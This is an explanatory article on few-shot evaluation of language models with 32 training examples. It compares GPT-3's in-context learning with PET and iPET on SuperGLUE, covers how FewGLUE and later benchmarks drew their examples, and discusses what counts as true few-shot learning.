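# Few-shot evaluation of language understanding with 32 training examples

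## The tasks, the models and the two ways of learning from examples

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of labelled examples. Language models, programs that compute which words are likely to appear in a stretch of text, used to need thousands of examples for each new task. In 2020, separate groups at OpenAI and LMU Munich reported respectable scores on a standard set of English comprehension tests after giving their models only 32 examples per task. What we can conclude from these scores depends on many details, including the tests themselves.

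The tests come from SuperGLUE, a benchmark, or fixed collection of tasks with agreed data and scoring rules. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, assembled it because models had already overtaken non-expert people on its predecessor, GLUE. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but the systems of the day could not, and chose eight. Their strongest baseline averaged 71.5 points, against an estimated 89.8 for people. Two models had passed the human figure by early January 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Those models could learn from the full training sets, nearly all of which a 32-example test withholds.

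### The eight tasks

Two of the tasks test entailment, or whether one text makes another true. In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), the model gets a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of two labels. In an invented example, the premise is "The storm wrecked the pier, so the ferry company cancelled its Sunday crossings", the hypothesis is "The ferries ran on Sunday", and the right label is not_entailment. That label covers both hypotheses that the premise contradicts and those it leaves open.

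CommitmentBank (CB) separates those two cases, so it has three labels. Its hypotheses are clauses taken from the premise, and the label depends on whether the speaker is committed to the clause being true. For example, the premise "Nils went down to the harbour office. Did anyone there believe that the boat had sunk?" is paired with the hypothesis "the boat had sunk". The label is neutral because the speaker only asks a question.

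The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) tests coreference, or which noun a pronoun refers to. Each item marks one pronoun and one noun, and the model must decide whether the pronoun refers to that noun. In "Lena thanked Ruth for the loan because she had needed the money", with "she" and "Ruth" marked, the answer is false because "she" refers to Lena. Getting this right takes some idea of how loans work, since grammar alone does not settle it. Word-in-Context (WiC) tests word sense. The model is given two snippets that share a word and must decide whether the word means the same in both. For "The current carried the swimmer out" and "The current in this wire is two amps", the answer is false.

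The other four are closer to ordinary reading comprehension:

- BoolQ pairs a yes/no question from a Google user with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer.
- COPA gives a sentence and two candidates for its cause or effect, one more plausible than the other.
- MultiRC gives a paragraph, a question and a list of possible answers, of which several may be right.
- ReCoRD gives a news article and a statement about it with one name blanked out, which the model must restore.

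| Task | Training | Validation | Test | Labels | Metrics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | entailment, not_entailment | accuracy |
| CB | 250 | 56 | 250 | entailment, contradiction, neutral | accuracy, macro-F1 |
| WSC | 554 | 104 | 146 | true, false | accuracy |
| WiC | 5,428 | 638 | 1,400 | true, false | accuracy |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,245 | true, false | accuracy |
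| COPA | 400 | 100 | 500 | choice 1, choice 2 | accuracy |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 4,848 | 9,693 | true, false (per answer option) | F1 over options, exact match |
| ReCoRD | 100,730 | 10,000 | 10,000 | a name from the article | F1, exact match |

These counts describe the files that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, distributes. Some differ from the figures that Wang and colleagues printed. They rounded some figures (6,000 training items for WiC, 2,500 for RTE) and gave CB 57 validation items, where the file has 56. Their figure of 300 test items for RTE is probably a mistake for 3,000. Their figures for MultiRC (5,100, 953 and 1,800) seem to count questions, while the table above counts answer options.

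### Splits and scores

A training set supplies the examples to learn from. Researchers use a development set, also labelled, to choose prompts, settings or when to stop training. They should use a test set only for the reported score, because a method adjusted to fit particular items will look better on those items than on new ones. Wang and colleagues kept the labels of the test sets private and let each user submit predictions for scoring at most twice a day and six times a month. Many few-shot papers instead use the public validation set as a test set and report scores on it.

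Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. It is easy to misread when one label is more common than the rest. On the WSC test set, a program that always gives the most frequent answer, without reading the sentences, scores 65.1%. The BERT model that Wang and colleagues trained on the full WSC data scored slightly lower, at 64.3%.

CB is unbalanced too, with few neutral items, so its second metric is macro-F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. The two combine into

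F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that always answers with the commonest label gets 48.4% accuracy on CB's test set. For that label precision is 0.484 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.652. The other two labels get zero, and the average drops to 0.217.

The exact-match score for MultiRC is even stricter, because a question counts as right only if the model judges all of its answer options correctly. Wang and colleagues compute the overall SuperGLUE score by averaging the metrics within each task and then averaging the eight tasks with equal weight.

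### Language models and ordinary fine-tuning

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has already been trained at length on unlabelled text. Training hides a piece of text, has the network predict it, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right piece more probable next time. These pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. Some models work from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, works this way; it has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Masked language models such as BERT and ALBERT fill in a blank anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides of it. They are far smaller than GPT-3; the version of ALBERT in the 32-example experiments has 223 million weights.

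The usual way to apply such a model to RTE was fine-tuning, which continues the training on labelled examples of the task. Wang and colleagues joined the premise and hypothesis with a separator, fed the pair to BERT, and took the list of numbers that BERT computes for a marker at the start of the input. A small classification layer turned those numbers into a probability for each label. This layer is new and learns only from the labelled examples, in which the labels are 0s and 1s that are not connected to the English words "yes" and "no".

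Ordinary fine-tuning has little trouble with a few thousand examples but struggles with 32. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), a model fine-tuned this way on 32 RTE examples reached 50.2% accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

### Examples in the input

In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so they are the same for every test item. The researcher writes the labelled examples into the model's input one after another, adds a test item without its label, and has the model continue the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it this way; some papers of that year call the method priming. Its RTE format gives the premise, then the hypothesis after the word "question:", then "True or False? answer:". The ferry item would come after all the solved examples, in the same format,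 and the prediction is the candidate answer to which the model assigns the higher probability as a continuation.

Brown and colleagues call learning few-shot when the input contains several demonstrations, one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction. GPT-3's maximum input length of 2,048 tokens limits the number of demonstrations to about 32 for SuperGLUE.

With those 32 examples, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the SuperGLUE test sets, slightly above the 69.0 of a BERT model fine-tuned on the full training sets. Its scores varied widely between tasks, with 92.0 on COPA but only 49.4 on WiC, which is chance level. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one that was already in its pretraining data.

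### Examples that change the weights

Prompt-based fine-tuning updates the weights, but it first rewrites every example as fill-in-the-blank text, the format used to pretrain masked models. Schick and Schütze proposed one such method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), in an earlier paper, *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020). PET uses a pattern to turn the input into text with a blank in it, and a verbalizer to assign a word to each label.

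For RTE, Schick and Schütze used four patterns. All of them put the hypothesis first, as a question, then the blank, then the premise; they differ only in punctuation and quotation marks. The verbalizer maps entailment to "Yes" and not_entailment to "No". The ferry item becomes:

"The ferries ran on Sunday? ____, the storm wrecked the pier, so the ferry company cancelled its Sunday crossings."

Most English speakers would put "No" in the blank without any instruction, and a well-trained masked model may well do the same before it has seen any labelled examples. Filling in the blank has this advantage over adding a new classification layer because the model has already learned how the label words are used.

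The model computes a raw score for every token that could fill the blank. PET uses only the scores of the label words and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

q(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ exp s(y′ | x)

Here x is the item, y is a label, s(y | x) is the score of that label's word in the blank, and the sum runs over all the labels y′. Suppose "Yes" scores 1.2 and "No" scores 3.0. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(3.0) about 20.09, so not_entailment gets a probability of 20.09 / 23.41, or 0.86, and entailment gets 0.14. These probabilities stay the same even if another word, such as "Sadly", scores higher than both.

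Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label. In this case it is about 0.15. If the right label had been entailment, it would have been 1.95, and the correction to the weights would have been much larger.

It is hard to tell which pattern works best without a large development set, so PET uses several and pools them.

1. The researcher fine-tunes separate copies of the masked model on the 32 examples, three for each pattern because results vary from run to run. For RTE that makes twelve models.
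2. The twelve together label a stock of up to 20,000 unlabelled items. Their raw scores go into a weighted sum, q(y | x) ∝ exp Σ w_p · s_p(y | x), where the weight w_p of a pattern p is proportional to the accuracy it reached on the training examples before any training. The output is a soft label, such as 0.86 to 0.14, which preserves the ensemble's uncertainty.
3. An ordinary model with a classification layer trains on the soft labels. It now has thousands of items, so the layer has enough to learn from.

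The third step mainly provides a single compact model rather than higher accuracy. When Schick and Schütze scored the ensemble directly, it averaged 68.0 over CB, RTE and MultiRC, slightly better than the final classifier's 66.6. The original PET also required each label word to be exactly one token. Answers in COPA, WSC and ReCoRD can be longer, so the later paper uses several blanks and fills the one with the most confident prediction first.

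A variant called iPET repeats the labelling. After the first round, each model gets a new training set, made by having a random quarter of the other models label unlabelled items and adding the items on which they are most confident. Schick and Schütze ran three generations, and the set grew fivefold each time, from 32 examples to 160 to 800. On the validation sets, iPET raised RTE accuracy from 69.8% to 74.0% but lowered the MultiRC scores.

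The gain on CB was larger, from 85.1% to 92.9% in accuracy and from 59.4 to 92.4 in macro-F1. A model that does well on two labels and fails completely on the third would get a macro-F1 of about 59 (the average of 89, 89 and 0). Plain PET therefore probably missed nearly every neutral item, which had little effect on its accuracy.

Schick and Schütze also tested in-context learning and PET on the same model, XLNet, with the same 32 examples. In-context learning scored 49.5% on RTE and 56.3% on CB, while PET scored 60.4% and 88.7%. This comparison favours PET because XLNet is far smaller than GPT-3 and in-context learning improves with model size.

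### The claim and its conditions

PET with ALBERT averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test sets, about two points more than GPT-3, with roughly 1/800 as many weights. People take a result like that to mean that the model learned the task from 32 examples. Seven things have to be true for the score to support that conclusion.

1. The draw is fair. A draw is one particular random selection of training examples from a larger dataset, and nobody may keep drawing until a lucky one turns up.
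2. No other labels were used. Labelled items from a related dataset count as other labels, and so does a large development set.
3. The settings were chosen honestly. Somebody picked the prompt, the learning rate and the number of training steps. If they did so by watching scores on the test items, the result is partly theirs.
4. The difference exceeds chance. On CB's 56 validation items, a single answer is worth 1.8 points.
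5. The test measures the ability it is named after. A model can get entailment items right by routes that have little to do with entailment.
6. The ability came from the examples. With patterns but no labelled examples at all, ALBERT scored 55.0% on RTE, against 69.8% for PET, so there the 32 examples seem to have contributed a good deal. For a model that already does well without any, the same final score would mean much less.
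7. The ability carries over to other data. A model that has learned entailment, and not just the habits of one dataset, should also cope with entailment items that different people wrote for a different purpose.

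## How a 32-example training set is drawn from a standard dataset

The number 32 goes back to GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. In most of their tests, Brown and colleagues used between 10 and 100 examples, depending on how many would fit, and for SuperGLUE they stopped at 32 in every task. The average score was still rising at that point. With fewer than eight examples per task, GPT-3 outscored the BERT model trained on all of SuperGLUE's roughly 125,000 examples. The comparison is loose because these GPT-3 scores come from the validation sets and BERT's score comes from the test sets.

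Even 32 examples are a tight fit for GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. With the test item included, there are 33 texts, which leaves about 62 tokens, or some 43 words, for each. An RTE item can be that short, but a MultiRC paragraph usually isn't. Schick and Schütze put the length of 32 MultiRC examples at more than 10,000 tokens, about five times the limit. Brown and colleagues nevertheless report using 32 examples for each of the eight tasks. Perhaps their MultiRC examples shared paragraphs, since several questions can go with each one. In that case, their MultiRC examples were less varied than their RTE examples.

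### Fresh examples for every test item

For six of the eight tasks, Brown and colleagues made a new draw for each test item. For the first RTE item, they picked 32 of the 2,490 training examples at random and put them in front of it. For the second item they picked another 32, and so on. For WSC and MultiRC, they used one draw for all the items.

GPT-3's evaluation drew a new set of 32 examples for each test item. CB has 250 test items, so its score involved 250 draws, with 8,000 places for examples in total. The training set has only 250 items, so each appeared about 32 times on average, and practically every label in the set contributed to the score. No single answer used more than 32 of them, so "32 examples" is accurate for each answer, but nobody could reproduce the whole score by labelling 32 CB items. The score is better understood as an estimate of how well GPT-3 does with a typical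 draw. A lucky draw has little effect on the score because it affects only one answer.

Fine-tuning methods are too slow to retrain with new examples for each test item. Schick and Schütze needed about 45 minutes to train one PET model on their graphics card, and RTE requires twelve models, which take nine hours in total. Repeating that for each of the 277 validation items would take 104 days. PET therefore needs a single training set for the whole test.

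### The FewGLUE recipe

Schick and Schütze built such a set for each SuperGLUE task and named the collection FewGLUE. They made it as follows:

1. Shuffle the task's whole training set with a fixed random seed and keep the first 32 examples. The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same order.
2. For WSC, take only positive examples, in which the pronoun does refer to the marked noun.
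3. For MultiRC and ReCoRD, take 32 questions, each with its answer options.
4. Add up to 20,000 texts without labels.
5. Score the trained model on SuperGLUE's official validation and test sets.

The WSC training examples are all positive because the model has to write out the noun that the pronoun stands for. A positive example supplies that noun, while a negative one, such as "she" paired with "Ruth" in the sentence about the loan, only rules out one candidate without giving the right answer. At test time, a program compares the model's noun with the marked one and converts the result to true or false. Brown and colleagues also used only positive examples. The 32 WSC examples are therefore not a random sample of the task, and someone starting from unlabelled sentences would have to label well over 32 to find 32 positive ones.

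In MultiRC and ReCoRD, "32 examples" understates how much data the model learns from. MultiRC's training questions have about 5.3 answer options each, so 32 questions provide about 170 labels. In ReCoRD, Schick and Schütze made a separate training example for every correct answer to a question and combined it with up to nine wrong names. They counted questions here because Brown and colleagues had done so, which keeps the comparison with GPT-3 fair.

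The unlabelled texts come mainly from the training sets themselves, with the labels removed. COPA provides only 400 and WSC 554. For CB and RTE, Schick and Schütze made up the shortfall with items from MNLI, a much larger entailment dataset. CB has 250 training items, so nearly 99% of its 20,000 unlabelled texts come from outside its training set. It is debatable whether a model with access to so many unlabelled texts has learned from only 32 examples.

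Schick and Schütze cut long inputs to 256 tokens, or 512 for MultiRC and ReCoRD. In COPA, they randomly swapped the two answer choices during training, which makes the 32 examples slightly more varied.

### The headline averages

The table shows test set scores, averaged where a task has two metrics. The last column is for T5, a model with 11 billion weights that held the record in 2020 after fine-tuning on the full training sets.

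| Task | GPT-3 | PET | iPET | T5, full data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CB | 63.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 95.4 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | 90.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| **Average** | **71.8** | **74.0** | **75.4** | **89.3** |

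These figures are from Schick and Schütze; Brown and colleagues put the T5 record at 89.0. With either T5 score, the few-shot methods were about 14 to 18 points behind a model trained on all the data. The gap was widest on WiC and RTE, and on WiC none of the few-shot methods did noticeably better than guessing. On COPA the gap was only a few points.

PET's 2.2-point lead over GPT-3 comes entirely from CB and WSC. On the other six tasks, GPT-3 is ahead by an average of just under 0.1 points. CB and WSC have the smallest test sets of the eight, with 250 and 146 items, so the lead depends on fewer test items than an average over eight tasks suggests.

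iPET's further 1.4-point gain over PET is even more fragile. On COPA, WSC and ReCoRD, iPET and PET have identical scores because Schick and Schütze reused the PET results. The rise in CB's macro-F1 from 60.2 to 79.9 accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 points. Much of that rise depends on how the model handles CB's neutral items, and the test set contains only 16 of them.

### Why the two sides had different examples

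Ideally, PET and GPT-3 would have learned from the same 32 examples. Schick and Schütze say this was impossible because GPT-3 had no single training set to copy for most tasks, and they asked for the sets for the other tasks but could not get them. They also could not run GPT-3 on FewGLUE themselves because OpenAI had not given them access to the model.

Schick and Schütze argued that the mismatch mattered little, because the GPT-3 team had told them privately that the choice of examples has little effect on GPT-3's performance. That may be right, but they cite no measurements for it. The claim also doesn't cover PET, and some of PET's scores changed a great deal when they trained it on two other draws. They suspect that GPT-3 is steadier because it gets less out of its examples.

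So on most tasks the comparison is between an average over many draws and PET's result on a single draw. That draw may have been luckier or unluckier than most, and we can't tell which from the headline averages.

### What can go wrong in a draw of 32

When two labels are equally common, a random draw of 32 examples is usually reasonably balanced, with about 95% of draws containing between 11 and 21 examples of each label. Balance is less likely for CB, whose training set has 115 entailment examples, 119 contradictions and only 16 neutral ones. The FewGLUE recipe does not balance them.

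The expected number of neutral items in a draw is

32 × 16 / 250 ≈ 2.05

For a draw to contain none at all, the first example must be one of the 234 other items out of 250, the second one of the remaining 233 out of 249, and so on for all 32:

P(no neutral item) = 234/250 × 233/249 × … × 203/219 ≈ 0.104

About 10% of draws have no neutral example, and another 26% have exactly one. So in more than a third of draws, the model gets at most one example of a label it is supposed to learn.

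If a label is missing from the 32 examples, ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn it, because training only lowers the output for that label. PET has an advantage because the model has already learned "maybe", the word PET uses for neutral. But training on 32 examples whose right answer is always "yes" or "no" will make "maybe" less likely too.

Suppose a model never answers neutral after such a draw but is otherwise perfect. CB's test set has 113 entailment items, 121 contradictions and 16 neutral items, so the model gets 234 of 250 right, an accuracy of 93.6%. If its 16 errors fall equally on the two other labels, the F1 scores are

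- entailment: 2 × 113 / (2 × 113 + 8) = 0.966
- contradiction: 2 × 121 / (2 × 121 + 8) = 0.968
- neutral: 0

This gives a macro-F1 of 64.5 and a combined CB score of 79.0 instead of 100. One missing label in one task can therefore lower the SuperGLUE average by 2.6 points, which is more than PET's lead over GPT-3.

GPT-3's procedure spreads this risk by drawing new examples for each test item. About 26 of its 250 draws for the CB test set would have had no neutral example, and most of those would have been used for test items that weren't neutral. If a fixed draw has no neutral example, every test item is affected.

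PET's macro-F1 of 60.2 on the test set suggests that it missed nearly every neutral item there too. This doesn't mean that FewGLUE's draw had no neutral examples, since iPET reached 79.9 from the same 32. On the validation set, the PET ensemble scored 76.2, but the final classifier distilled from it scored only 59.4, so the ability to recognise neutral items seems to have been lost in distillation. However, the validation set has only five neutral items. Recognising one of them rather than none, without wrongly labelling anything else neutral, raises macro-F1 by about 11 points.

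### Other ways to draw

The simplest way to ensure that no label is missing is to draw a fixed number of examples for each one. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, which introduced the LM-BFF method, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) drew 16 per label, giving 32 examples for a two-label task and 48 for a three-label task. For a task that involved predicting a number, they split the data at the median and treated the halves as two labels. They also set aside a development set of the same size, so a two-label task needs 64 labelled examples in total.

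A balanced training set is easy to draw from a dataset that is already labelled, but much harder to build for someone with a new task and time to label only 32 items, which is the situation the test is meant to imitate. CB's training set, for example, has only 16 neutral items. Gao and colleagues did not use CB, but their design would have used all 16 for training and left none for the development set. Someone starting with unlabelled text would have had to label the whole set to find them.

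Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) deliberately made the training sets in *FLEX* uneven, because real training sets are rarely balanced and imbalance can lower performance. Their benchmark consists of episodes, each a complete few-shot problem with its own training and test examples. For each label in an episode, a program picks a number from 1 to 5 and draws that many training examples. An entailment task with three labels therefore has between 3 and 15 training examples, and one label may have five times as many as another. FLEX has 90 such episodes per dataset, a number that Bragg and colleagues chose by simulating how reliable the resulting averages would be. Another 90 episodes have no training examples. FLEX provides no development set or unlabelled text, because few-shot methods are supposed to help where extra data is expensive.

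*FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese benchmark, is closer to FewGLUE. It has 32 training and 32 development examples for tasks with two or three labels, and between 8 and 16 per label for tasks with many more. One task sorts app descriptions into 119 categories and has 928 training examples, which is few only relative to the number of categories. Xu and colleagues made several training and development sets for every task because results from small sets vary. They also provided a public test set for research and a private one for the leaderboard.

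Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues designed *CLUES* to measure what additional examples contribute. Its training sets are nested, so the set of 30 contains the set of 20, which contains the set of 10. A rise in score from 10 to 30 examples therefore can't be due to an entirely different draw. Each task has five such series. Most tasks have only around 200 test items, so a single answer changes the score by about half a point. CLUES is also unusual in giving people the same training examples as the models. Three new annotators worked through each set, saw the right answer after every attempt, and then took the test. This makes the comparison with human performance fairer than in SuperGLUE, where the models could learn from thousands of examples.

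In 2021, THUDM released a 64-example version of FewGLUE with *FewNLU*, a toolkit for few-shot tests. It partly reuses the original 32 examples. The developers wanted to know how much the number of labeled examples matters and whether few-shot methods could get closer to the performance of models trained on the full data.

| Design | Labelled training examples per task | Draws per task | Development set | Unlabelled text |
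|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewGLUE | 32; 32 questions in MultiRC and ReCoRD | 1 | none | up to 20,000 |
| FewGLUE, 64 labels | 64 | 1 | SuperGLUE's validation set | yes |
| LM-BFF | 16 per label | 5 | same size as training set | none |
| CLUES | 10, 20 and 30, nested | 5 | none | none |
| FewCLUE | 32 for two or three labels; more for tasks with many | several | usually same size as training set | up to 20,000; none for coreference |
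| FLEX | 1 to 5 per label, uneven | 90 | none | none |

Bragg and colleagues count GPT-3's test as a single episode in a similar table. This is right for WSC and MultiRC but misleading for the other SuperGLUE tasks, where each test item had its own random draw of training examples. GPT-3's scores on those tasks therefore depend less on luck than scores from any design with one fixed training set.

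### One fixed draw or several

Schick and Schütze knew that PET's scores depend on which examples are drawn, so they kept the draw fixed and published the FewGLUE files for everyone to use. Otherwise, if one method scored 70 on its own 32 examples and another scored 73 on a different 32, the difference might have nothing to do with the methods. According to ecosyste.ms' *FewGLUE* (2020), an index entry for the repository, Schick created it on 11 September 2020 and last changed it five days later, so a result from 2020 and a later one can refer to exactly the same examples. A fixed draw also stops researchers from drawing again until they like the result, and it saves compute because each method has to train on only one set.

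Gao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem, arguing that several random splits give a more robust measure of performance and a better idea of how much it varies. A single draw can't show that variation. Its score measures how well a method learns from those particular 32 examples, but people want to make a claim about 32 examples in general.

Using the same 32 examples for every method does not guarantee a fair ranking either. If the set has too few neutral examples, some methods will cope with the shortage better than others. A method that learns a lot from unlabelled text may come out ahead on that set and fall behind on one with five neutral examples. Over time, researchers who develop methods on the same 32 examples will also tend to keep the ideas that work on them, even if nobody intends to adapt to that set.

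The two positions are easy to combine, as Bragg and colleagues do in FLEX. They fix many draws in advance, use the same ones for every method, and ask for the result on each. If one draw is unusually hard, it will probably lower all the scores, and the differences between methods remain informative. The drawback is computing time. Training and testing their own model on all the episodes took 48 hours on a graphics card, and methods that search for prompts or train a dozen models need far more.

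Sharing the examples doesn't make results fully comparable. THUDM warn users of their toolkit that the same WSC experiment, with the same code and settings, gave very different results on two types of graphics card. Versions of the underlying software also mattered. By 2021 researchers also differed in their development sets, use of unlabelled text and ways of choosing settings. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) retested several leading methods under one set of rules and found that earlier researchers had misjudged both the methods' scores and the gaps between them. No method was consistently best on most of the tasks.

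### Later use

Current models accept inputs hundreds of times longer than GPT-3's, so the original reason for stopping at 32 examples no longer applies. It is unclear how widely researchers still use FewGLUE, or whether any leading lab reports 32-example SuperGLUE scores for its new models.

Entailment tasks like CB have stayed in use longer than the procedure of drawing 32 training examples. MERA, a Russian test suite, includes an entailment task adapted from the Russian counterpart of CB, with 438 training, 220 validation and 438 test items. Its developers turned the task into instructions with ten wordings. One of them tells the model to answer 1 if the hypothesis follows from the situation, 2 if it contradicts it and 3 if it does neither, and to add nothing else. The model has to learn what the labels mean from the instruction, whereas a draw of 32 examples can show this only if it includes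 every label.

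## What counts as using only 32 examples

Even when the 32 training examples are drawn fairly, researchers may have looked at other labels while building the method. If someone tries ten prompts on RTE's 277 validation examples and keeps the best one, the result depends on 309 labels, even though the model trains on only 32. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that researchers had greatly overestimated few-shot learning by not counting these extra labels.

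### Three settings

Perez and colleagues start from a quantity that anyone choosing a method would like to know, its expected loss:

EL(A, R) = E [ L( A(D_train, R); D_val ) ]

A is the learning algorithm, including every choice someone has to make, such as the model, the prompt and the number of training steps. D_train is the training set, and R stands for chance factors such as the order of the examples. A(D_train, R) is the resulting trained model. L is that model's loss on D_val, a set of new examples from the same source, and E is the average over many draws of both sets. The expected loss is how badly the method would do on new examples, on average, if we could repeat the whole experiment with fresh data each time.

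Researchers don't have enough labelled data to compute exactly how well each method performs, so they estimate it and choose the method with the best estimate. The three settings differ in which labels researchers use for the estimate.

- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the labels come from other datasets. A researcher might choose a learning rate that works well on small samples of film reviews and news articles, and then use it for RTE.
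- In tuned few-shot learning, the model trains on a few examples, but the researcher chooses the prompt or settings with a large labelled set from the same task.
- In true few-shot learning, the researcher makes every choice with the few given examples alone.

Perez and colleagues argue that the tuned setting should not count as few-shot learning, because anyone with 277 extra labelled examples could also train on them. They say the fair comparison is with an ordinary model that learns from all 309. That comparison probably overstates how much the extra labels help when they are used only to choose a prompt. Choosing one of 16 prompts conveys at most four bits of information, while 32 yes/no labels can convey 32. But four bits can matter a lot if some of the prompts work and others fail. A tuned score shows what a model can do with a good prompt, but someone with only 32 examples might not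 have found that prompt.

### Hard cases

GPT-3 falls under tuned few-shot learning. According to Perez and colleagues, its developers tried different prompt wordings and numbers of examples to raise its validation accuracy. Each prompt still contained at most 32 examples, but its form depended on labels from additional examples.

PET is harder to classify. Schick and Schütze used no development set for SuperGLUE. They took the settings from their earlier PET paper, and their patterns for RTE and CB resemble those they wrote for MNLI. If labels from the earlier datasets influenced those choices, PET belongs to the multi-distribution setting. Perez and colleagues suspect that nobody designs such an elaborate method without looking at validation scores at some point. They have no direct evidence, and it would be hard for any researcher to prove that they hadn't looked.

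Inheriting settings from an earlier paper on the same benchmark is worse. If a team copies a learning rate that another team tuned on RTE's validation set, the validation labels affect its result even though it never looked at them.

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) designed T-Few as a fixed recipe to work on any new task without tuning. But they developed it on nine datasets that included RTE, CB, WSC and WiC. For example, they kept two extra terms in the training loss after these raised accuracy on the nine datasets from 60.7% to 63.3%. So T-Few counts as tuned on RTE, although none of its settings is specific to RTE. On a task that wasn't used in development, T-Few uses no extra labels from that task.

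PET's result is best described as learning from 32 labelled examples and up to 20,000 unlabelled texts per task. The unlabelled texts do not add to the number of labels, but Perez and colleagues define true few-shot learning as using only the small training set. They treat unlabelled data as an extra assumption, which researchers should state so that others can compare methods fairly. Unlabelled texts are easier to get for some tasks than for others. A bank that wants to sort customer messages already has thousands of them and lacks only the labels. Nobody has a ready stock of COPA items, because people have to write them, and labelling an item once it is written takes almost no extra work.

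Earlier training on a related labelled dataset makes a much bigger difference. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced EFL, which trains a model on MNLI's several hundred thousand labelled pairs before it sees the target task. With eight examples per label, or 16 in total, EFL reached 85.8% on RTE, averaged over five draws. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.0% with the same number of examples, and LM-BFF reached 63.3%.

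EFL's main idea is to turn other tasks into entailment. For instance, a film review becomes the premise, and a sentence stating that the review is positive becomes the hypothesis. RTE is already an entailment task, so on RTE, EFL amounts to ordinary fine-tuning after training on MNLI. The gain of about 31 points therefore comes from MNLI's labels.

Wang, Fang and colleagues ruled out tuning as a problem by using no development set and fixing their settings in advance, but their model had learned entailment from MNLI before it saw any of the 16 RTE examples. It would be accurate to say that the model adapted from MNLI to RTE with 16 examples. Exposure to the task during pretraining causes the same problem and is harder to detect.

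### Choosing with the training examples alone

True few-shot learning uses the same 32 examples both to train the model and to choose the settings. Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing this.

Cross-validation (CV) divides the examples into K equal groups, called folds. It holds out one fold, trains on all the others, measures the loss on the held-out fold, and repeats this until every fold has had its turn:

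CV = (1/K) Σ L( A(all folds except k); fold k )

Minimum description length (MDL) selection puts the folds in order and trains only on the earlier ones:

MDL = (1/K) Σ L( A(folds 1 to k − 1); fold k )

An invented case has four labelled examples, one per fold, and two prompts, A and B. The table gives the probability the model assigns to each example's correct label. Under cross-validation, the input always includes the other three examples. Under MDL, the model predicts the first label with no examples, the second with one, and so on. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, as in PET's training.

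| Example to predict | CV, prompt A | CV, prompt B | MDL, prompt A | MDL, prompt B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Average loss** | **0.45** | **0.40** | **0.52** | **0.83** |

Cross-validation selects prompt B and MDL selects prompt A, because B only works well once the input contains several examples. The name "description length" comes from data compression. The better a model predicts the labels, the shorter the message needed to send them to someone who already has the texts and the same model. Sending the four labels takes about 3.0 bits with prompt A and 4.8 bits with prompt B, which is more than the four bits needed to write them out as 0s and 1s.

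Both criteria are fragile when there are so few examples. If B had given the correct label of example 4 a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4, its cross-validation loss would have been 0.57, and A would have won. Even with 32 examples, a single correct label given a probability of 0.01 adds 0.14 to the average loss, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

### How well the choices worked

Perez and colleagues ran their main test of prompts on LAMA, a collection of factual statements to complete, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 kinds of fact, and they had about 12 prompts for each. They tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion weights, using five labelled examples at a time and averaging over all 120 possible orders. They compared the prompt they chose using each criterion with the average prompt, which represents a random choice, and with the prompt that scored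 best on held-out items.

The chosen prompts closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average and the best prompt, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

The prompt choices were also unreliable. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 55% of the time, and in roughly a quarter of cases it lowered accuracy by about 13%. With the largest GPT-3 model, it lowered accuracy by as much as 40% in one case out of 20.

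Perez and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they repeated the LAMA test with up to 40 examples, on models of up to 6.7 billion weights. More computation did not help either. Using more examples addresses the objection that five, far fewer than 32, were too few to test the criteria fairly.

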